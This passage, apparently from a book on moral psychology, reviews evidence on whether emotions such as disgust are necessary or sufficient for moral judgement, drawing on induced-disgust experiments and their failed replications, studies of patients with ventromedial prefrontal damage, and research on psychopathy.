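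These experiments can test two claims. The amplification claim is that disgust makes people judge a wrong act more harshly. The moralisation claim is that disgust can make people condemn an act they would otherwise think innocent. Avramova and Inbar reviewed the research in 2013 and found very little evidence for moralisation. Prinz needs something like moralisation to occur, because he holds that an emotion is sufficient for a moral judgement as well as necessary.

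### Hypnosis and a blameless student

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotized 64 people who were highly susceptible to hypnosis. They told some to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read the word "take" and the others whenever they read "often", and told everyone to forget the instruction. The participants then read six stories about offences such as shoplifting and bribery, and marked on a line how wrong each offence was. The researchers converted the marks to a scale from 0 (not at all morally wrong) to 100 (extremely morally wrong).

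Each story had two versions with the same meaning. In one story, for example, a congressman either "will take bribes from" the tobacco lobby or "is often bribed by" it. Every participant read three stories that contained their trigger word and three that didn't. The suggestion seems to have worked, because when assistants later asked whether people would like to "take" a cookie, those with "take" as their trigger word took about half as many as the others.

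Wheatley and Haidt analysed the 45 people who had forgotten the instruction. On average, they rated offences at 73.9 when the story contained their trigger word and 64.7 when it didn't (r = 0.34, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention). In a second experiment, with 63 of 94 participants in the analysis, the averages were 73.4 and 69.6 (r = 0.27), and the difference was significant in only one of two statistical tests. The word did not significantly change how much people disapproved of side issues, such as indoor shopping malls for the shoplifting story, so it didn't simply make every answer more negative.

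May objects that the participants were unusually easy to hypnotise, that the effect appeared in only a few of the stories, and that it was too small to turn approval into condemnation. In the first experiment, only two stories individually showed a significant difference. The rating for bribery rose from 79 to 91, which fits May's description, since people plainly condemned it either way. The rise from 43 to 68 for sex between second cousins is harder to dismiss, but the scale doesn't mark where disapproval begins, so we can't tell whether anyone's verdict changed. In the second experiment, no individual offence showed a significant difference.

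Prinz's claim depends mostly on a story that Wheatley and Haidt added to the second experiment. Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. People who read the story without their trigger word rated the wrongness of his behaviour at 2.7, and those who read it with the word rated it at 14.0. One participant explained, "It just seems like he's up to something." Several gave no explanation, much like the students who were dumbfounded about Julie and Mark.

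Wheatley and Haidt report that "some participants" condemned Dan, but not how many. The number can't be worked out from the average. Each person read only one version, so probably about thirty people read Dan's story with their trigger word in it. If six of them had rated him at 60 and the other twenty-four at 2.7, the average would have been about 14. If all thirty had rated him at 14, the average would have been the same, but arguably nobody would have condemned him, because 14 is close to "not at all morally wrong".

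If most of these people felt disgust and didn't condemn Dan, then disgust is not sufficient for a moral judgement. A defender of Prinz could answer that the people who didn't condemn him felt no disgust. The average disgust rating for his story was only 20.9, so the suggestion may have failed in many of them. To settle this, we would need to compare each person's disgust with their verdict.

### Dirty desks and bitter drinks

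Few people respond strongly to hypnosis. In *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* (2008), Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues induced disgust by more ordinary means. In four experiments, they exposed people to a foul-smelling novelty spray, seated them in a filthy work area, asked them to recall something physically disgusting, or showed them a film scene in which a drug addict searches a filthy toilet. Disgust made moral judgements more severe in all four, but in the last three only among people who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations. The film experiment also included a sad film, which did not have the same effect.

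In 2011 Prinz, Kendall Eskine and Natalie Kacinik ran a similar experiment. They gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet fruit punch or water, and asked them to rate the same six offences that Wheatley and Haidt had used. The people who had the bitter drink judged the offences much more harshly. Researchers often express such a result as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Here *d* was 1.09 compared with water and 1.22 compared with punch. Among the political conservatives it was 2.21, but there were only 19 of them.

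### What happened when others looked again

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined the results of 50 experiments on the amplification claim, 19 of them unpublished. The average effect was *d* = 0.11. That is a shift of about one and a half points on a 100-point scale if individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 14 points, as they did in later work with the bitter drink. The average was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

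The gap suggests publication bias, which arises when experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published. Landy and Goodwin also looked for it within the published work. Small experiments give more variable results than large ones, but their results should fall above and below the average about equally often. Here, too many fell above it. A procedure called trim-and-fill estimates how many experiments are missing from the low side and adds them to the calculation. It added ten, and *d* fell to −0.01.

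That correction assumes that the lopsided pattern comes from missing experiments. The pattern could partly have another cause. For example, the smaller experiments may have used stronger ways of making people feel sick. But the unpublished experiments that Landy and Goodwin collected give nearly the same result without that assumption.

Even 0.11 may be too high. Landy and Goodwin point out that someone working at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter who left it that way, and that viewers of the toilet scene may disapprove of the addict. These experiments may therefore have caused moral disapproval along with disgust, and the disapproval could have made participants judge the stories more harshly.

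The evidence for moralisation was slightly stronger than the evidence for amplification. In 13 experiments on acts with nothing wrong in them, like Dan's, the average *d* was 0.21. The published experiments again showed a larger effect (0.33) than the unpublished ones (0.14), and the unpublished result could easily be due to chance. Landy and Goodwin call the evidence preliminary. It is the best remaining support for the idea that an unrelated feeling can create a moral judgment, though it consists of small shifts near the bottom of the rating scale.

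The meta-analysis also found stronger effects for tastes and smells than for pictures, and almost none when people only imagined or remembered something disgusting, so the bitter drink was a good candidate for a real effect. In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (2020), Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues reported eleven repetitions of that experiment, with 1,137 participants in the United States and Europe. The drink did disgust people, who rated it 5.8 out of 7 for disgust on average. But their moral ratings averaged 70.7, compared with 68.9 for those who drank water and 71.3 for fruit punch.

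In one analysis, Ghelfi and colleagues did find significantly harsher judgements after the bitter drink than after water, but disgust can't easily explain this, because people who had the pleasant punch were just as harsh. Across all participants, both differences were reliably smaller than 0.3 standard deviations. The results for conservatives are less certain because that comparison included only 142 of them, but they too were harsher on average after the punch than after the bitter drink.

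Defenders of the original findings could reply that disgust may influence a judgement only when people mistake its source, for example by taking a reaction to a smell for a reaction to the story. In a pilot study, Schnall's team had people put their arms into a disgusting goo and found no effect, perhaps because the participants knew why they felt sick. People who have just swallowed a bitter drink may also know why they feel disgusted. But that would have been equally true in the original bitter-drink experiment, so it should have failed too.

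The hypnosis result also failed to appear in a similar experiment without hypnosis. David and Olatunji conditioned people to feel disgust at the word "part" and then showed them stories about offences, half of which contained the word. Its presence made no difference to how wrong they thought the offences were.

Later experiments raise the question of whether disgust affects moral judgement differently from other kinds of discomfort. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had people judge offences while holding a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. The ice water, which is uncomfortable but not disgusting, produced the most severe judgements. In a second study, people with a hand in the imitation vomit recommended harsher punishment for offences against purity than for other offences, and those with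 a hand in ice water did the reverse.

In *Scents of right and wrong*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 36 Chinese undergraduates to judge the same six acts three times, two weeks apart, beside an open bottle of strawberry essence, fishy essence or water. The students condemned acts of harm, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more strongly with the fishy smell than with the strawberry, which could mean that the strawberry made them lenient. The smells did not change their judgements of impure acts, such as drinking urine, although some theorists would expect disgust to affect these most. Among 93 children aged three to six, the smells affected only the four- to five-year-olds. An effect that appears for harm in one experiment, for purity in another, and in one age group out of several may be real but fragile, but chance would also produce a pattern like this.

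### Turning feelings down

If disgust makes people harsher, removing it should make them more lenient. Schnall and two other colleagues showed people the toilet scene and then had some of them wash their hands. Those who washed judged offences less harshly, apparently because washing relieved their disgust. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated the experiment with enough participants to have a 99 per cent chance of detecting such an effect, but found no difference.

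Drugs can also weaken a feeling. Propranolol, a common heart medicine, reduces bodily arousal by blocking some of the effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline. In an experiment reported in 2013, Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues gave healthy volunteers either propranolol or a placebo, then presented them with dilemmas about harming one person to save several. The drug made people less willing to accept the harm when it was close and personal. If bodily arousal makes people recoil from such harm, the drug should have made them more willing to accept it.

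This is awkward for Prinz, who thinks an emotion is the perception of a pattern of bodily changes. But the propranolol lowered the volunteers' heart rates without changing their reported mood, so it may have left the relevant emotions largely intact. Heart rate is also only one part of the pattern Prinz describes.

### Anger and happiness

Researchers have tested emotions other than disgust less often. May describes two studies by Angelika Seidel and Prinz. People who listened to irritating noise condemned violations of others' autonomy more than people who didn't, and people who listened to uplifting classical music were more inclined to praise good acts and to regard them as obligatory. The shifts were again small, and both studies came from the same laboratory.

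An experiment on anger by Goldberg and colleagues, which Avramova and Inbar review, suggests that beliefs can determine whether a feeling affects unrelated judgements. Participants watched a video of a man beating up a helpless teenager, then recommended punishments for people who had carelessly injured someone in unrelated incidents. Participants who were angrier about the beating recommended more punishment if they believed that the attacker had escaped justice, but not if they had heard that he was caught and punished. If anger simply made judgements harsher, hearing about the attacker's punishment should not have changed its effect.

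### Would a competent judge keep the verdict?

Even if the hypnosis had worked perfectly and every participant had condemned Dan, Jones would deny that their disgust was enough for a moral judgement, because she expects a competent judge to withdraw a verdict that hypnosis fully explains. If a participant is told about the trigger word and says, "Oh, then he did nothing wrong", she is treating her judgement as something that needs a reason. But if she accepts that she has no other reason and insists that choosing discussion topics is wrong anyway, we may doubt that she knows what "wrong" means.

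Wheatley and Haidt explained the experiment to the participants and removed the suggestion, but they did not report asking for new ratings, so we don't know how many would have withdrawn their verdicts. One participant had remembered the instruction all along and wrote that the word still affected the ratings: "I would wonder why and then make up a reason to be disgusted." Knowing the cause of the disgust didn't stop it from affecting this person's ratings, which looks like evidence against Jones. But a rating may record a reaction that the person wouldn't stand by, and the comment suggests that this participant had a low opinion of the made-up reasons.

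Prinz could agree that people would withdraw the verdict and still count it as a moral judgement. He could call it a mistake by the participant's own standards, like Ruth's disgust with the colleague who works from home, because the participant has no standing sentiment against choosing discussion topics. She corrects the mistake when she learns about the hypnosis. Similarly, a man who discovers that his thermometer is broken stops believing that he has a fever, but he did believe it until then.

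This shows that a judgement can be genuine even though the person later withdraws it, but it doesn't show that disgust was sufficient. Jones can reply that the disgust amounted to a moral judgement only because it occurred in someone ready to give it up for good reasons, and that this readiness is a further requirement. She thinks such responsiveness to reasons favours either the warrant view, on which people judge whether an emotion is appropriate, or a theory that doesn't base moral judgement on sentiment at all. Both are compatible with what happened in the experiment.

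Prinz also faces a difficulty because he counts disgust as moral only when it comes with dispositions to feel guilt and shame. Nothing suggests that the hypnotised participants would have felt ashamed of choosing discussion topics themselves. He could drop this requirement for momentary judgements, but he would then need another way to distinguish a moral verdict from nausea.

Disgust seems to have affected some participants' judgements indirectly, by changing what they believed about the person they were judging. The one who wrote that Dan was "up to something" had apparently gone from feeling uneasy to suspecting a bad motive, which is a reason to condemn someone.

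### From passing feelings to standing ones

The evidence now counts heavily against the claim that passing disgust much affects moral judgement. This removes some of Haidt's most direct evidence and most of the experimental support for Prinz's claim that emotions are sufficient for moral judgement. But the failure of the disgust experiments is much weaker evidence about whether people need emotions about an act itself to judge it.

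Nina Strohminger argues in Emotion Researcher that we could have learned little about this from the experiments, even if they had succeeded. A sad mood might well lower people's marks in a mathematics exam, but nobody would conclude that mathematics requires emotion. Integral emotions also arise later than incidental ones. A reader's anger at a description of a rape comes after she learns what happened, whereas disgust at a bad smell is there before she starts reading and may affect which details she notices. One could even argue that incidental disgust should have *least* effect on judgements that normally involve emotion, because a stronger feeling about the act would overwhelm it.

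The few findings about integral emotion do not especially favour sentimentalism. Landy and Goodwin describe an experiment by Royzman, Goodwin and Leeman about a person who could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. Participants' beliefs about which choice would cause the least harm predicted their judgements better than the balance between their disgust and their sympathy did. The review *Do Emotions Play an Essential Role in Moral Judgments?* concludes that people reliably feel emotions only when they judge conduct that affects themselves or people they value. If that is right, many everyday judgements about strangers contain no emotion, contrary to Prinz's account of judgements at the moment people make them. His account of standing beliefs could survive, because someone who feels nothing about the theft of a stranger's bicycle may still be disposed to get angry if his own sister's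 is stolen.

Lasting tendencies to feel predict moral judgement better than passing feelings do. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found that those who are more easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly, with a correlation of 0.23. Landy and Goodwin's *d* of 0.11 for passing disgust equals a correlation of only 0.06. However, the higher correlation doesn't show that disgust causes harshness. A strict person may pay more attention to dog mess on the pavement, and so feel disgusted more often.

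The link may not be specific to disgust or to morality either. According to *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2019), people who are sensitive to many kinds of feeling make more extreme evaluations of many kinds. May also reports that Royzman and colleagues could not reproduce a well-known result about disgust sensitivity, from Nichols's follow-up on disgusting table manners, when they used a much larger sample and measured sensitivity two weeks before asking about the breaches.

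Being easily disgusted is a general tendency to recoil from things such as mould and open wounds, not a sentiment about a particular kind of act. A squeamish man may not object to a theft that would outrage a surgeon who is used to blood.

If the man at lunch took part in one of these experiments, a foul smell might move his rating of hitting by a point or two, or it might do nothing. Neither result would show whether he would be angry if he saw a stranger slap a child, because the smell would change his feelings for a few minutes but not his dispositions. To test whether his belief consists in a disposition to feel, we would have to remove that disposition and see whether he still believed that hitting is wrong.

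## What happens to moral judgement when emotion is lost or never develops

Researchers cannot ethically remove someone's capacity for guilt to see what happens to their principles, so they study people whose emotions are already impaired. Burst blood vessels, tumours and accidents sometimes damage the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (VMPFC), a brain region behind the bridge of the nose that people need for normal emotional responses to choices and to one another. Some people suffer this damage in middle age, after learning right and wrong normally, and a few suffer it as babies. People with psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include a lack of guilt and empathy, seem never to have developed these emotions normally, though most have no visible brain injury.

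Suppose the man at lunch injured his VMPFC last year and no longer feels anger or guilt. If present dependence is true, he should have lost his principle about hitting, or at least the ability to apply it. If only developmental dependence is true, he should still have the principle, but someone who injured the same region in infancy should never have acquired it properly. If neither is true, both should judge hitting much as other people do, however they behave. These predictions assume that the emotions are completely gone, but some remain in every group researchers have studied.

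### Losing normal emotion as an adult

A patient known as E.V.R. was thirty-five and a successful accountant when surgeons removed a tumour from his frontal lobes. He remained highly intelligent but later lost his job, his savings and two marriages. When the neurologists Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested him, he could think of sensible ways to handle social problems, predict the likely results and reason normally about Kohlberg's dilemmas. Neurologists call this combination of intact social knowledge and disastrous conduct *acquired sociopathy*.

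The name exaggerates how badly these patients treat others. In 1999, University of Iowa researchers who had studied more than 25 adults with such damage reported that the patients generally didn't steal or attack people, and that their poor decisions mostly hurt themselves. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) reviewed the research on VMPFC damage and describe blunted affect, poor decisions and inappropriate social behaviour. They also list problems with memory, imagining the future and working out what options are worth. Any of these last three problems could alter a moral judgement even in someone whose feelings were normal.

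Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, compared six people who had suffered VMPFC damage on both sides of the brain as adults with twelve people whose brain damage lay elsewhere and twelve healthy people. Everyone read 50 short stories and said whether they would take a particular action to achieve a particular result. Eighteen stories had no moral content. Eleven described impersonal harms, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 described personal harms, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

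The patients answered the non-moral and impersonal stories much as everyone else did. On the personal stories, they differed from the comparison groups only when the choice was hard. In eight of these stories, including one about abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, virtually everyone in the comparison groups refused to do the harmful thing, and so did all six patients. In the other 13, people in the comparison groups disagreed with one another because the harm would achieve something important, such as saving a number of people by smothering a baby. In all 13, a larger share of the patients than of either comparison group said yes.

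The patients' odds of saying yes to these harder stories were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. For example, if a healthy person had a 40 per cent chance of agreeing, a patient would have about a 76 per cent chance. With only six patients, this difference was barely statistically significant, but the difference between the patients and people with other brain damage was clearer.

Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules. The rule against abandoning a baby for one's own convenience doesn't conflict with any other rule. In the smothering story, the rule against killing conflicts with a rule to save as many people as possible. Healthy people also feel horror at the thought of killing the baby, which leads many of them to refuse. The patients feel less horror, so they more often choose to save the larger number. On this account, feeling helps people settle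 conflicts between moral rules, but people can apply a rule without much feeling when no other rule conflicts with it.

Another result fits this explanation. A separate group of healthy people rated the proposed acts in the easy stories about as emotional as those in the hard ones. If people always needed a strong feeling to reject such an act, the patients should have given abnormal answers to the easy stories too.

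These answers are predictions about oneself, and someone might predict that he would smother the baby while still thinking it wrong. But later experiments with VMPFC patients found the same increase when the stories took another person's perspective, so this probably doesn't explain the result. A poor imagination doesn't seem to be enough to explain it either, because the men with hippocampal damage whom McCormick and colleagues tested also had trouble picturing the scenes but were stricter than healthy people.

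### Murder attempts that fail

The dilemmas don't show whether patients judge normally when only one rule applies. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, gave nine patients more ordinary stories. In one story, a woman puts white powder in her friend's coffee. She believes it is either sugar or poison, and she is either right or wrong. The four versions are a harmless act, an accident, a successful poisoning and a failed attempt. Participants rated her action from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally permissible).

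The patients' ratings differed significantly from those of seven people with other brain damage and eight healthy people on only one of the four combinations, failed attempts, which the patients rated as more permissible. All nine patients also rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidents, so trying to poison a friend and failing seemed less bad to them than poisoning her by mistake. The comparison groups tended to rate accidents as more permissible than failed attempts, but the difference was not significant.

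This is harder to reconcile with the idea that a stated rule is enough in easy cases. Attempted murder brings no benefit that could outweigh the rule against it. Patients with VMPFC damage typically keep their general knowledge of moral norms, and these nine understood the point of the stories, because they rated failed attempts as worse than harmless acts. They seem to have noticed the bad intention but given it too little weight.

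Young and colleagues think the patients lacked the aversive emotions that people normally feel on learning that someone intends harm. Such patients respond weakly to events they have to infer or imagine, but their responses to actual outcomes are often normal or even exaggerated. Intentions have to be inferred, so the patients may have judged by the outcome instead. But the researchers did not measure emotion during the task or show that making the patients feel more would have corrected their ratings.

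The explanation also weakens the patients' normal ratings as evidence against Prinz. If they still respond emotionally to actual harm, those responses may have helped them condemn the successful poisoning. Prinz would have more difficulty with the story about abandoning a baby, because that was also an imagined event and every patient in the earlier experiment refused to abandon the baby.

The nine patients had lived with their injuries for about 15 years on average, and one, aged 69, for 34 years. If moral judgements needed ongoing normal emotion, we might expect them to have deteriorated more widely over that time. But some cached values may have lasted, as the learning rule discussed earlier allows.

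### What these patients still feel

Koenigs and colleagues had a clinical neuropsychologist rate their six patients' empathy, embarrassment and guilt, using interviews and reports from their families. All three emotions were severely impaired in five patients. The sixth had moderate impairments of empathy and embarrassment but only a mild impairment of guilt, so at least one patient could still feel guilty. All six had abnormal skin-conductance responses to emotionally charged pictures.

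Anger survives more fully. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. VMPFC patients reject unfair offers more often than other people, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to exaggerated anger at being frustrated. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* similarly describes adults with this damage as emotionally blunted except for outbursts, often provoked by frustration.

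A patient who is angry about receiving a bad offer may not be angry when someone else receives one. Such anger could come from losing money rather than from disapproving of unfairness. According to the review *The neurobiology of moral sense*, people with VMPFC damage tend to be indifferent to violations of moral rules and show little empathy for the victims. On Prinz's theory, a full sentiment against unfairness would include a disposition to feel guilty about making an unfair offer. Most of these patients probably have little or no such disposition.

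The man at lunch could have much the same injury and still get angry if someone slapped *him*. His anger would be little evidence of whether he still had a sentiment against hitting. A better test would be to show patients one stranger mistreating another, measure their anger, and compare it with their verdict. If patients with no measurable response condemned the act as firmly as patients with some response, residual feeling could not easily explain their normal judgements. With half a dozen patients, though, the comparison would be very uncertain.

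Frontotemporal dementia is a less precise version of the same test. The disease gradually destroys parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, and often changes personality before it noticeably affects memory. In 2005 Mario Mendez and two colleagues found that patients in the early stages still knew what counts as moral behaviour and judged an impersonal dilemma normally, but gave unusual answers when the dilemma involved harming someone directly. Young and colleagues cite this alongside the findings on VMPFC injuries as evidence that emotion affects such judgements. However, dementia spreads and can also damage the temporal regions that support general knowledge, so a patient who eventually stopped condemning theft might have lost the rule itself, not just the feeling that went with it.

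### Damage before morality is learned

In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and three colleagues described two young adults who had suffered brain injuries before any moral education. The first was a twenty-year-old woman whom a vehicle had run over when she was fifteen months old. She appeared to recover within days, but at three she stood out because scolding and physical punishment had little effect on her. She later stole from her family and other children, lied constantly, physically abused people and never expressed guilt. By fourteen she needed the first of several placements in treatment facilities.

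The other patient, a man of twenty-three, had a frontal tumour removed when he was three months old. His problems were mild in his first years at school, and he managed to graduate from high school. He then ran up large debts, committed petty thefts, lied without any obvious motive and occasionally assaulted people. He had a child but did not meet his obligations as a father. Both patients grew up in stable homes with attentive parents, and their siblings behaved normally.

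The two performed normally on intelligence tests and in school subjects. On Kohlberg's test, however, they mostly asked how someone facing a moral dilemma could avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. They also thought of few solutions to conflicts between people and paid limited attention to how those involved would feel. People injured as adults can generally answer such questions. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the early injuries had prevented the two from acquiring complex moral knowledge, whereas people injured as adults keep the knowledge but have trouble using it.

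Kohlberg's test can't fully establish this, because it scores the reasons people give, and Turiel's work with children suggests that those reasons can be a poor guide to how someone judges. The two patients might have known that stealing is wrong but explained it in a childish way. Their behaviour doesn't settle the question either, since many people steal while knowing that it is wrong.

In *Arrested development*, Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014) asked people for decisions about particular acts instead of reasons. They tested eight people who had damaged the VMPFC at sixteen or younger and nine who had suffered early damage elsewhere in the brain. As Ulu (2014) explains in a commentary, *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer*, they compared these groups with the six patients and twelve healthy people from Koenigs's experiment. The comparison between early and late injury therefore relies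 on the same six adults as that experiment.

People again said what they would do in each of the 50 stories. In some, they could benefit themselves by breaking a moral rule, for instance by lying on a tax return or harming an annoying boss. People with early VMPFC damage said they would break the rule significantly more often than every other group. The six people injured as adults rarely said they would, much like healthy people. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) adds that people accepted more selfish acts the earlier they were injured. Those injured before age five accepted the most, followed by those injured during their school years.

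The early group gave ordinary answers to stories with no moral content. They also accepted lying to protect others from physical harm about as often as everyone else did, which suggests that other people's welfare mattered to them. But they seem to have had difficulty giving it enough weight when it conflicted with what they wanted. Like the adults with VMPFC damage, they were more willing than the comparison groups to cause harm in the hard dilemmas.

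The best available evidence for developmental dependence comes from comparing two groups of patients with VMPFC damage. Both have reduced emotion now, but only those injured early in life accept selfish wrongdoing unusually often. Erik Asp, one of the researchers, suggests that once people have learned the basic rules, later VMPFC damage doesn't affect how they judge acts of simple self-interest. A child who grabs a toy normally learns from the other child's tears that grabbing has bad consequences, but a child with a damaged VMPFC may see the tears and not come to dislike grabbing.

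Even so, "Would you lie on your résumé?" is a different question from "Is it wrong to lie on your résumé?" Someone who often lies may honestly answer yes to both. The early group could have learned the rule but acquired little reluctance to break it, which would have produced the same result. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask both questions about the same acts.

### What else early damage takes away

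Brain injuries in infancy can impair reasoning as well as emotion. Both patients in the 1999 report had trouble with a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead, and the woman did very badly at working out a card-sorting rule from feedback. In a gambling task, both kept choosing cards that offered large immediate rewards but lost them money in the long run. People injured as adults make the same choices, so the gambling result can't by itself explain why the early cases are worse.

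A general inability to learn can't explain it either, because both patients had learned to read, spell and do arithmetic normally. They could have learned the sentence "stealing is wrong" in the same way. They seem to have lacked the ability to learn from punishment and the prospect of loss. In the gambling task, healthy people begin to show a slight rise in skin conductance before making a risky choice. These two patients didn't, although both had a normal skin response to a sudden loud noise.

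Whether this explanation rivals developmental dependence depends on what counts as emotion. If the people in the early cases failed to learn because bad outcomes didn't leave a negative value attached to the actions that caused them, they lacked a form of affect that need not have been guilt or anger. The early cases would then support the claim that children need affect to learn morality, but not the narrower claim that they need the emotions in Prinz's theory.

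Other differences between the groups have little to do with emotion. An injury to a growing brain may disturb the development of regions connected to the damaged one. It may also change how others treat the child. A girl who keeps hitting her classmates may lose friends and end up in institutions, where she has fewer chances to learn how people ordinarily get along. Someone injured at forty has already spent decades applying moral rules with a healthy brain, and that practice might matter as much as the emotions he felt as a young child.

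The man in the 1999 report had damage beyond the VMPFC. His right frontal lobe was extensively damaged, including its outer side, while his left was unharmed. Most studies of VMPFC damage describe single cases or fewer than ten patients, and early injuries are especially rare. A few older reports describe other people with early frontal damage and lifelong social problems, but later work found that outcomes vary.

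Anderson and colleagues claimed only that their patients had failed to acquire social knowledge in the usual way. They suggested that teaching with a different balance of reward and punishment, perhaps aided by drugs, might work. If it did, emotional learning would be the normal route to moral knowledge but not the only possible one. Nobody has yet shown that a child with this damage can learn morality by another route.

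### Psychopathy and the moral/conventional distinction

People with psychopathy are much easier to find than people with early VMPFC damage. Clinicians usually assess them with the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which gives a score from 0 to 40 based on traits such as callousness, dishonesty and impulsiveness. In North America, researchers have traditionally used 30 as the cut-off, although the traits seem to vary continuously.

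In 1995 Blair put Turiel's questions to ten patients with psychopathy and ten without it. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, those with psychopathy were in psychiatric hospitals and legally classified as having Psychopathic Disorder. Blair expected these patients to treat hitting like a breach of classroom etiquette, based on his theory of how children come to dislike hitting.

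They did fail to separate the two kinds of offence, but in the opposite direction, tending to say that breaches of convention would be wrong even with permission. They were also less likely than the other patients to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair suggested that they condemned both kinds of offence to show how well they had learned the rules, perhaps in the hope of getting out.

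Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task so that calling every offence moral would be a less useful way to look good. They asked 109 prisoners to sort offences into moral and conventional ones, knowing that the list contained both kinds. If a list has eight of each, a prisoner who calls all sixteen moral will get eight wrong, so he has to use whatever he knows about the difference to do well.

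The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they performed, but some components of psychopathy did, and so did intelligence, which is unrelated to psychopathy. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that people with psychopathy can't know what is morally wrong. This conclusion is cautious, since the link with some components could still reflect a subtle problem.

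The new format probably explains much of the change from Blair's result, because it removes the advantage of exaggerating. But it also tests something slightly different, because the researchers marked answers against a standard classification. A prisoner could score well by knowing how most people classify offences, whatever he thought of them. The samples also differed. Blair tested twenty hospital patients, so his result may partly reflect chance or something peculiar to that group.

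It is also unclear how much the task reveals about morality. *Psychopaths and blame* points out that an act can meet some of its criteria and not others. Pinching someone hurts him, but is plausibly less serious than blocking the entrance to a motorway in the rush hour. A boxer can waive his right not to be punched, yet the rule against punching people is still a moral one. Someone who gives unusual answers on one criterion may therefore understand morality but have an unusual view about permission or seriousness.

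### How people with psychopathic traits judge

The moral/conventional task tests how people classify rules. In other studies, people judge particular acts, usually in dilemmas like those in Koenigs's experiment. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser gave such dilemmas to offenders with psychopathy, other offenders and healthy people, and all three groups thought personal harms less permissible than impersonal ones. The researchers concluded that people with psychopathy know right from wrong but don't care.

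Other experiments found differences. In one with prisoners, those with psychopathy were more willing to accept impersonal harms, but only those who also had low anxiety were more willing to accept personal ones. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, and at 0.10 with less mature reasoning on tests in Kohlberg's tradition. The first correlation means that differences in psychopathy account for less than 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers to the dilemmas.

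These effects are small, and may still overstate the problem, because Marshall and colleagues counted sacrificing one person to save several as the atypical answer, and many philosophers would defend that choice. They did not include the moral/conventional task, so their figures can't be used to decide between Blair and those who failed to find his result. In a second analysis, they found preliminary signs that the moral concerns people consider relevant vary with psychopathy. Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl's *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders* (2011) similarly found that, among 222 prisoners, those with higher psychopathy scores gave weaker support to preventing harm and to fairness.

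A small average effect can also hide opposing effects that cancel out. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that total psychopathy scores had no meaningful link to moral decisions in a study of offenders, but that some components predicted opposite kinds of decision. Someone who is callous and calm may judge differently from someone who is impulsive and easily angered, even if both have the same total score.

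Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) used the four-way design with intentions and outcomes to compare 20 prisoners with psychopathy and 25 without. Those with psychopathy judged harmful accidents more permissible than the other prisoners did, but judged the other cases normally. VMPFC patients are too lenient about failed attempts to harm. Missing emotion could explain both patterns if VMPFC patients feel little about a harmful intention and prisoners with psychopathy feel little about a victim's pain. But most adults would probably agree that a blameless accident is permissible, so it isn't obvious that the prisoners with psychopathy were making a mistake.

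If feeling affects how much weight people give to a victim, psychopathy should affect moral judgement most when an act is wrong mainly because it distresses the victim. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* tested this in community samples and found that people with more psychopathic traits judged it more acceptable to frighten others. The paper's explanation is that recognising what is wrong with frightening someone requires affect, whereas standard dilemmas test abstract principles that people can work out from general knowledge. In *Psychopathic traits predict moral judgements in five moral domains*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that how unpleasant people found the acts partly explained the link between psychopathic traits and unusual judgements. This result is correlational, so people may find acts less unpleasant because they already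 think them less wrong.

### Knowing, endorsing and doing

When a person with psychopathy says that stealing is wrong, he may only be reporting what others think. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a test of this in which researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable and asked others whether society would. If psychopathic traits affected only people's own standards, those traits should not predict answers about society. The results suggested that the unusual answers of people with these traits came partly from their own standards and partly from not knowing what others think.

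Judging an act also differs from choosing to do it. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports on 102 students who answered both "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you?" about the same dilemmas. Those with more psychopathic traits, especially the emotional ones, were more likely to say they would harm one person to save several, but not more likely to call it acceptable. Students with a few callous traits are very different from prisoners with psychopathy, but the study of offenders in *Rational, emotional, or both?* also found no significant link between psychopathy and answers to the judgement question.

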